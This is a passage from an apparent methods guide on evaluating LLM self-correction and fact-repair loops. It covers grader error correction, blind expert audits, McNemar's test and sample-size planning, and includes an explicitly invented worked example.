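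The researchers also had GPT-5.4 repeat 906 of the verifier's decisions with the same passages. The two models agreed on 74.2% of them. About 48% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each rejected claims, and Cohen's kappa expresses agreement relative to that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was 0.505 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which by convention counts as moderate. GPT-5.4 had written the answers itself, so it might miss its own errors. It also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had wrongly flagged, so requiring both models to agree before flagging a claim would have left almost half of those mistakes in place.

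The verifier's results varied between runs. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. A claim that passes one check may fail the next, so a correction loop can stop because the verifier missed an error.

This study is good evidence that a loop with outside information can correct a model's factual errors. The verifier was a separate model and was given guideline passages that the generator didn't have, so the study is not evidence for intrinsic self-correction. One internist did all the clinical review, so the study also can't show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

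### Deleting, replacing or rewriting claims

The cardiology loop always rewrote the claims it rejected. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared rewriting with two simpler repairs. It used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents and in which people marked every unsupported passage. A trained detector flagged 916 answers as faulty. A verifier then marked 3,014 of their 7,926 claims as unsupported by the documents.

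The first repair deleted these claims. The second replaced each claim with a similar passage from the source, or deleted it if that wasn't possible. The third asked a model to rewrite each claim and fell back on the other two repairs if that failed. One answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

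Three models from different families then checked each complete answer for remaining unsupported content. The last three columns give the percentage-point drop in the share of answers each model flagged.

| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

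All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. Deletion reduced errors most but kept the least of the original text, 64.3%, while rewriting kept 80.1%. The judges' estimates of the size of the effect differed widely, with the largest nine times the smallest for deletion and more than 18 times the smallest for rewriting. Gemma judged over 94% of answers faulty both before and after every repair, so its verdicts could show little improvement. A self-correction study that used only one of these judges could have reported a large gain or almost none.

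The third repair also tested rewriting less than its name implies. Of the 3,014 claims, only 913 ended up with an accepted rewrite, and the system deleted 1,642 because neither a rewrite nor a source passage passed its checks.

The human labels allow a more direct estimate of the effect of deleting flagged claims. The researchers could match 6,921 claims to these labels, and 1,206 of them overlapped a passage that people had marked as unsupported. The verifier flagged 1,035 of those 1,206, along with 1,549 claims that people had not marked. Deleting every flagged claim would raise precision from 82.6% to 96.1% but would also remove 27% of the supported claims.

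Because of these false alarms, the system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which people had found no errors. Nobody rated the usefulness of the edited versions, so the study doesn't show whether readers would prefer them. The amount of text kept can also be misleading. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu, and this counted as retained content.

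### Checking whether a cited page exists

A program can check a few claims directly. If a model cites a web page, for example, a program can request the address and test whether a page loads. The result doesn't depend on what any language model has learned, so the check can't repeat the generator's factual errors.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents with web access. It counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of it. By this definition, 3% to 13% of addresses were invented, depending on the model. The archive is incomplete, so some of these addresses may once have worked.

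The researchers then gave three models a tool that performs this check and asked them to correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of cited links that failed to load fell sharply.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

This is one of the clearest successes for revision with outside feedback, but a model has to act on the feedback. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the same tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work.

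The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses from earlier answers in a real browser, 89% led to a working page or a working site that restricted access. The other 11% were dead, so the final failure rates are probably somewhat higher than the table shows. The models also used the same tool during revision, so its mistakes could affect the final count. A separate browser test of the final citations would avoid this.

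A live web address shows only that a page exists. The page may be about something else or repeat a false claim. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier audit of four AI search engines, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. A loop that checks addresses could make this problem harder to see if a model replaces a dead link with a working but irrelevant one. Someone still has to read the page and compare it with the claim.

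### Designing a blind expert audit

Reviewers should not know which answer came first, as in the reference checks described earlier. Even without labels, they can recognize a revised answer by a phrase such as "on reflection" or by its more careful tone. It is safer to split both answers into claims, shuffle them and show reviewers one claim at a time, with the question and just enough context to understand it. As with a model grader, the researcher should hide everything else that the loop produced. A claim that appears in both answers needs only one review.

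A researcher who wants to measure only the change in the number of true claims can check just the claims that revision changed, deleted or added, because unchanged claims are equally true in both versions. Deleted claims are easy to forget because they don't appear in the final answer, but without checking them the researcher can't tell useful deletions from harmful ones. Estimating how accurate the final answers are also requires a sample of the unchanged claims.

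The sample should include claims that the critic accepted as well as those it flagged, with extra claims on which two models disagree. In the cardiology study, the internist found errors in 3 of 11 accepted claims that the second model disputed, but in only 2 of 89 that it did not. Because the sample then contains too many disputed claims, the researcher has to weight each group by its share of all claims:

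error rate = Σ (group's share of all claims × error rate in the group's sample)

Of the 300 accepted claims that the second model reviewed, 11 were disputed. Weighting the error rates for undisputed and disputed claims by their shares of the 300 gives an estimate of (289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11), or 3.2%, whereas dividing 5 errors by 100 claims would give 5%. A researcher would also need a large sample, roughly 1,100 randomly chosen claims, to measure a rate of about 3% to within 1 percentage point.

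Reviewers should use sources that were not used in the loop. If the loop retrieved an outdated passage and the reviewer relies on it too, the reviewer will repeat the mistake. For the cardiology questions, a reviewer could read the full current guideline and the trials behind it. The reviewer should check claims from both versions against the same sources and record which source settled each claim. Reviewers should treat the reference answer as only one piece of evidence, because it may also be wrong.

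Experts make mistakes too, especially with difficult claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the others, and 120 of the 143 contained a deliberate error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, whereas labelling every claim as unsupported would have scored about 84%. The specialists' score implies that they missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors.

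The reviewers' accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI agents. The agents misled them on only 2.8% of the hidden claims in the published breakdown. This strongly supports showing reviewers counter-evidence, but doing so makes their final verdicts depend partly on a model. A self-correction audit can get both independent verdicts and the benefit of counter-evidence by recording each reviewer's verdict before showing them evidence from a model. That model should come from outside the loop, since the generator or critic might repeat its own errors persuasively. Hidden claims with known answers are worth including in any audit because they measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

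Two people should judge each claim separately and a third should settle disagreements, as in the study by Feng and colleagues, but the published data should include the original verdicts. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two annotators working from the same instructions agreed on 78% of claims, with a kappa of only 0.50. Some claims will remain undecided after every source has been checked. The researcher can calculate the gain twice, counting these claims first as true and then as false. If revision appears to help in one calculation and do harm in the other, the reviewers need better evidence to tell which is right.

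## A worked evaluation from first score to verdict

Experts can rarely check every answer in a study, but their verdicts on some answers can help correct the score for all of them. The invented study below uses such verdicts and the checks from earlier sections to test a reported gain.

A team asks a model 1,000 short factual questions. The model answers from memory, criticises its answer and rewrites it once. A program extracts the final answer from each response, and a grader model from another family compares it with the reference. The grader marks 62.0% of the first answers and 69.0% of the revised ones as correct, so the reported gain is 7.0 percentage points.

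The team first checks the format, because the program found no answer in some of the first responses and counted them as wrong. When the team rereads these responses with a restricted output, the grader accepts 25 of them as correct, so the first score should have been 64.5%. The program could read all the revised responses, so their score stands and the gain shrinks to 4.5 points.

### Correcting for grader error

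The grader passed the swap test, so it follows the references, but it may still reject true answers and accept false ones. Sensitivity is the share of true answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of false answers that it rejects. A grader with a specificity of 0.90 accepts 10% of false answers.

An earlier section gave a formula for the gap that such errors create between the observed rate, which is the share of answers that the grader accepts, and the true rate. Solving it for the true rate gives

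true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model graders. The team estimates the two rates by having experts judge a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. If the experts look up the facts instead of relying on the references, the correction also covers grading errors caused by wrong or incomplete references.

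In the invented study, the experts check a sample of first answers and find a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.90. The team uses these rates for both rounds:

- First answers: (0.645 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) = 63.4%
- Revised answers: (0.690 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) = 68.6%

Correcting for the grader's errors raises the gain to 5.2 points. When a grader has the same error rates in both rounds, the measured difference is smaller than the true one, in this case 86% of its size, and the correction reverses that.

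### Separate error rates for first and revised answers

The team has assumed that the grader makes errors at the same rates on revised answers as on first ones. The experts now check a sample of revised answers too. Sensitivity is still 0.96, but specificity has fallen to 0.80, so the grader now accepts 20% of wrong answers, up from 10%. The true rate for revised answers is therefore (0.690 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.80 − 1) = 64.5%.

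| Step | First answers | Revised answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's original scores | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Unreadable answers restored | 64.5% | 69.0% | +4.5 |
| Corrected with the first round's error rates | 63.4% | 68.6% | +5.2 |
| Corrected with each round's own error rates | 63.4% | 64.5% | +1.1 |

The third row overstates the gain by 4.1 points. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula for this error. When sensitivity stays the same, it reduces to

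overstatement = rise in false acceptance × share of revised answers that are wrong / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The sensitivity and specificity come from the first round, and the result is 0.10 × 0.355 / 0.86 = 0.041. Dividing by 0.86 makes the error larger, so correcting with the wrong rates can be worse than not correcting at all.

Li found this in practice with coding agents, systems that write and edit software. Three model judges assessed 35 agents' solutions to 250 programming problems, and automated tests showed which solutions worked. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of failed solutions, depending on the agent, and all three tended to accept more failures from more capable agents. Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer agents. Estimates of the difference between the two agents were off by an average of 3.8 points when based on the judges' uncorrected verdicts.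 When Li corrected the newer agent's score using the judges' error rates on the older agent, the average error rose to 19.5 points.

Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can even leave them ranked in the wrong order. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points.

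These studies show that using the same grader error rates for both rounds is an assumption that needs evidence. They compared different models or agents, so they don't show how often revision itself changes those rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues state the assumption explicitly in their method. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often scientific reviewers raise similar points, and calls a comparable assumption plausible but untested. For comparisons between groups, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction within each group, using that group's own error rates.

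Published studies often report the grader's error rates for only one round, or not at all. A reader can still calculate how much those rates would have to change to explain the whole gain. In the invented study, a rise in false acceptance from 10% to about 22% would be enough. Zhou's arithmetic experiment found a larger rise after training, so a reader could not rule out this explanation without evidence from the revised answers.

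### How much uncertainty calibration adds

Measuring the grader's error rates against expert verdicts is called calibration, and the rates are only estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of a corrected score as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate and n the number of questions. Experts estimate the specificity q₀ from m₀ wrong answers and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ right answers. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and the other two come from calibration.

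Suppose the experts' samples contained 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each round. The standard errors of the corrected scores are then 2.6 and 3.2 points. The gain is 1.1 points, with a 95% margin of about ±8.0 if the two scores are treated as independent, for a range of −6.9 to +9.1. This margin is somewhat too wide because both rounds use the same questions, but uncertainty from calibration alone would give a margin of about ±6.2 points.

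The 10-point fall in specificity is uncertain too. With 100 wrong answers from each round, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 20 points. The team has some evidence that the grader became more lenient, but only a rough idea of how much.

Reducing the margin from calibration to ±2 points would take about 960 right and 960 wrong answers per round, or more than 3,800 in total, but the study has only 2,000. Even for the smaller calibration, experts would have to check about 275 randomly sampled answers per round to find 100 wrong ones, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

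The problem is worse with a poor grader, because the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, approaches zero. In Fiedler's biology example, it was only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers. Correcting each model's score with the grader's error rates on that model's answers put Gemma 3 behind by 0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The interval no longer favored the wrong model, but it was too wide to show which model was better.

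A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require the two error rates. Experts check both answers to a random sample of questions, and the team subtracts the grader's average overstatement of the gain in that sample from the gain the grader measured on all the questions. If the grader found a gain of 5.0 points in the sample and the experts found 1.5, the overstatement would be 3.5 points. Subtracting that from the grader's 4.5-point gain on all the questions would give a corrected gain of 1.0 point.

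*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for a single score, this approach gives narrower intervals than the older correction. However, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that this approach becomes biased when the share of right answers differs between the experts' sample and the test. The older correction is therefore safer when the experts' sample is deliberately balanced between right and wrong answers, and the newer one suits a random sample.

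The grader may add little to the experts' verdicts in either case. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated whether calibrating a judge would take fewer human labels than checking answers directly. On a multiple-choice test, it would for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings, even under ideal conditions.

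A judge's accuracy can mislead when most of the answers it judges are correct. In another pairing, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken about four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

### Comparing repairs with breakages

The team can avoid most of this uncertainty by checking the changed answers directly. Revision changed the stated fact in 180 of the 1,000 answers, so the other 820 need no check. Experts check both versions of the 180 without knowing which came first. They find that revision corrected 60 answers and made 49 correct ones wrong. In the remaining 71 pairs, both versions are right or both are wrong.

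The net gain is 11 right answers, or 1.1 points. The numbers are invented to match the gain in the last row of the table. Measuring the gain this way took 360 expert verdicts. Calibrating the grader for both rounds would have taken roughly 550 and given a much less precise result.

If revision has no overall effect on accuracy, a changed answer is as likely to be a breakage as a repair. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, measures how far the counts depart from an equal split:

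(repairs − breakages)² / (repairs + breakages) = (60 − 49)² / (60 + 49) = 1.11

The p-value is about 0.29, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 29% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend either this version of the test or the mid-p variant, which gives nearly the same result here. They advise against the exact version, which gives 0.34, because it misses too many real differences.

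The test cannot correct for a biased grader. Suppose the team had used the grader's verdicts, which changed from wrong to right on 105 questions and from right to wrong on 60. The statistic would be 12.3 and the p-value below 0.001. The result would look conclusive even though much of the difference came from more lenient grading.

Real experiments can also fix and break similar numbers of answers. Kumar and colleagues tested a repair loop on school arithmetic problems, with a judge that had the information it needed. The loop fixed 23 solutions and broke 29. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points, but the interval for the change ran from −6.7 to +3.0, so the experiment showed neither clear harm nor clear benefit.

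### How many questions the study needs

For the invented study, the 95% interval for the gain on similar new questions runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points. The team has not shown that revision helps, but it has not ruled out a useful gain either. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which can be written as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

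Here g is the gain and d is the share of questions on which the answer changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size g if it is real. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes 80% power as a common minimum.

With d = 0.109 and g = 0.011, the team would need about 7,000 questions. If the gain were really 5.2 points and d stayed the same, about 300 would be enough. With 1,000 questions, the study could detect a gain of about 2.9 points or more with at least 80% power.

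Kotawala warns that people using common calculators can easily get half the correct number of questions. The calculators often return the sample size per group for two independent groups, and adjusting that figure for paired questions leaves out part of the variance. In one example, three of the five calculators and formulas tested gave 515 questions when used this way, but the correct number was 1,028. For the invented study, the same mistake would give about 3,500 questions.

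A team planning a new study should base its sample size on the smallest gain that would matter to users rather than on the gain in a small pilot, which may be far from the true one. It should also fix the number of questions in advance, because adding questions until the p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely.

### Explanations and checks

A gain can shrink under these checks and still be real. *ACE* (2026) describes a system that edits presentation slides and corrects its own work. Self-correction raised one of its ratings by 0.94 when the model that guided the corrections did the grading, but by only 0.61 and 0.56 when two models outside the loop did. Regrading identical outputs changed the rating by at most 0.17, and in blind comparisons people preferred the corrected versions more often than the originals. The task was not factual, but the smaller gain is more credible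 because it held up with other graders.

The next table lists the main alternative explanations for a higher factual score.

| Rival explanation | Check | Supports real improvement | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop used the answer key | Remove the key from prompts, feedback and stopping rules | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| The first prompt was worse | Give the first prompt the same instructions and tools | Revised answers are still better | The new first answers are as good |
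| The loop used more computing | Compare it with a neutral second attempt and a vote at equal cost | The loop beats both | Either does as well |
| The team chose the best round afterwards | Fix the round and test it on new questions | The gain recurs | It shrinks to near zero |
| First answers were unreadable | Read all finished answers again with a restricted output | Most of the gain remains | Most of it came from recovered answers |
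| Revision improved wording or layout | Put both versions in the same plain format | The gain remains | The scores become similar |
| References were wrong or incomplete | Run the swap test, then have experts check answers that moved towards or away from the reference | Experts also find a gain | The gain depends on faulty references |
| The grader became more lenient | Measure its error rates separately for each round | The gain remains after correction | It appears only with shared error rates |
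| Critic and grader shared the generator's errors | Have experts check a random sample of answers that both accepted | Few new errors are among them | Many repairs turn out to be false |
| Revision removed difficult claims | Count true claims lost and right answers withdrawn | True claims are kept or added | Precision rises only because the answers contain less |
| The difference was due to chance | Apply McNemar's test to expert-checked changes | Repairs clearly outnumber breakages | The interval includes zero or a loss |

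The interval in the last row includes zero, so we lack evidence of improvement, but revision could still have an effect. In the invented study, the unreadable answers and the more lenient grading account for most of the reported 7.0 points, and chance could explain the rest.

### A cheaper version for a small team

A small team can get most of the benefit by using its human checks on changed answers. The model calls are usually cheap, so it can keep all 1,000 questions and do the following:

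1. Fix the prompts and the number of rounds, and keep the references out of the loop.
2. Count unreadable answers in both rounds, and recover any answers they contain.
3. List every question on which the stated fact changed, and draw 100 of these pairs at random.
4. Have one person look up the facts for both versions, with the order hidden.
5. Multiply the share of all answers that changed by the net share of checked pairs that improved.

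If 18% of answers changed and the person found 33 repairs and 27 breakages among the 100 pairs, the estimated gain would be 0.18 × (33 − 27)/100, or 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.8 points for these 1,000 questions. Checking the pairs takes 200 lookups, and this result would already make a reported gain of 7.0 points look doubtful.

The random draw matters because *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) found that checking only the pairs on which two graders disagree worked markedly worse than choosing pairs uniformly at random. The best method it tested reduced the number of human labels by only about 10%, so a small team loses little by using a simple random sample.

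This version does not measure overall accuracy, because nobody checks the 820 unchanged answers, which may contain errors the model repeated in both rounds. It also cannot establish a gain as small as 1 point on new questions. With only one reviewer, the team doesn't know how many verdicts a second person would dispute. Without a vote or a neutral second attempt for comparison, the team also can't tell whether a real gain came from the criticism or from the extra attempt.
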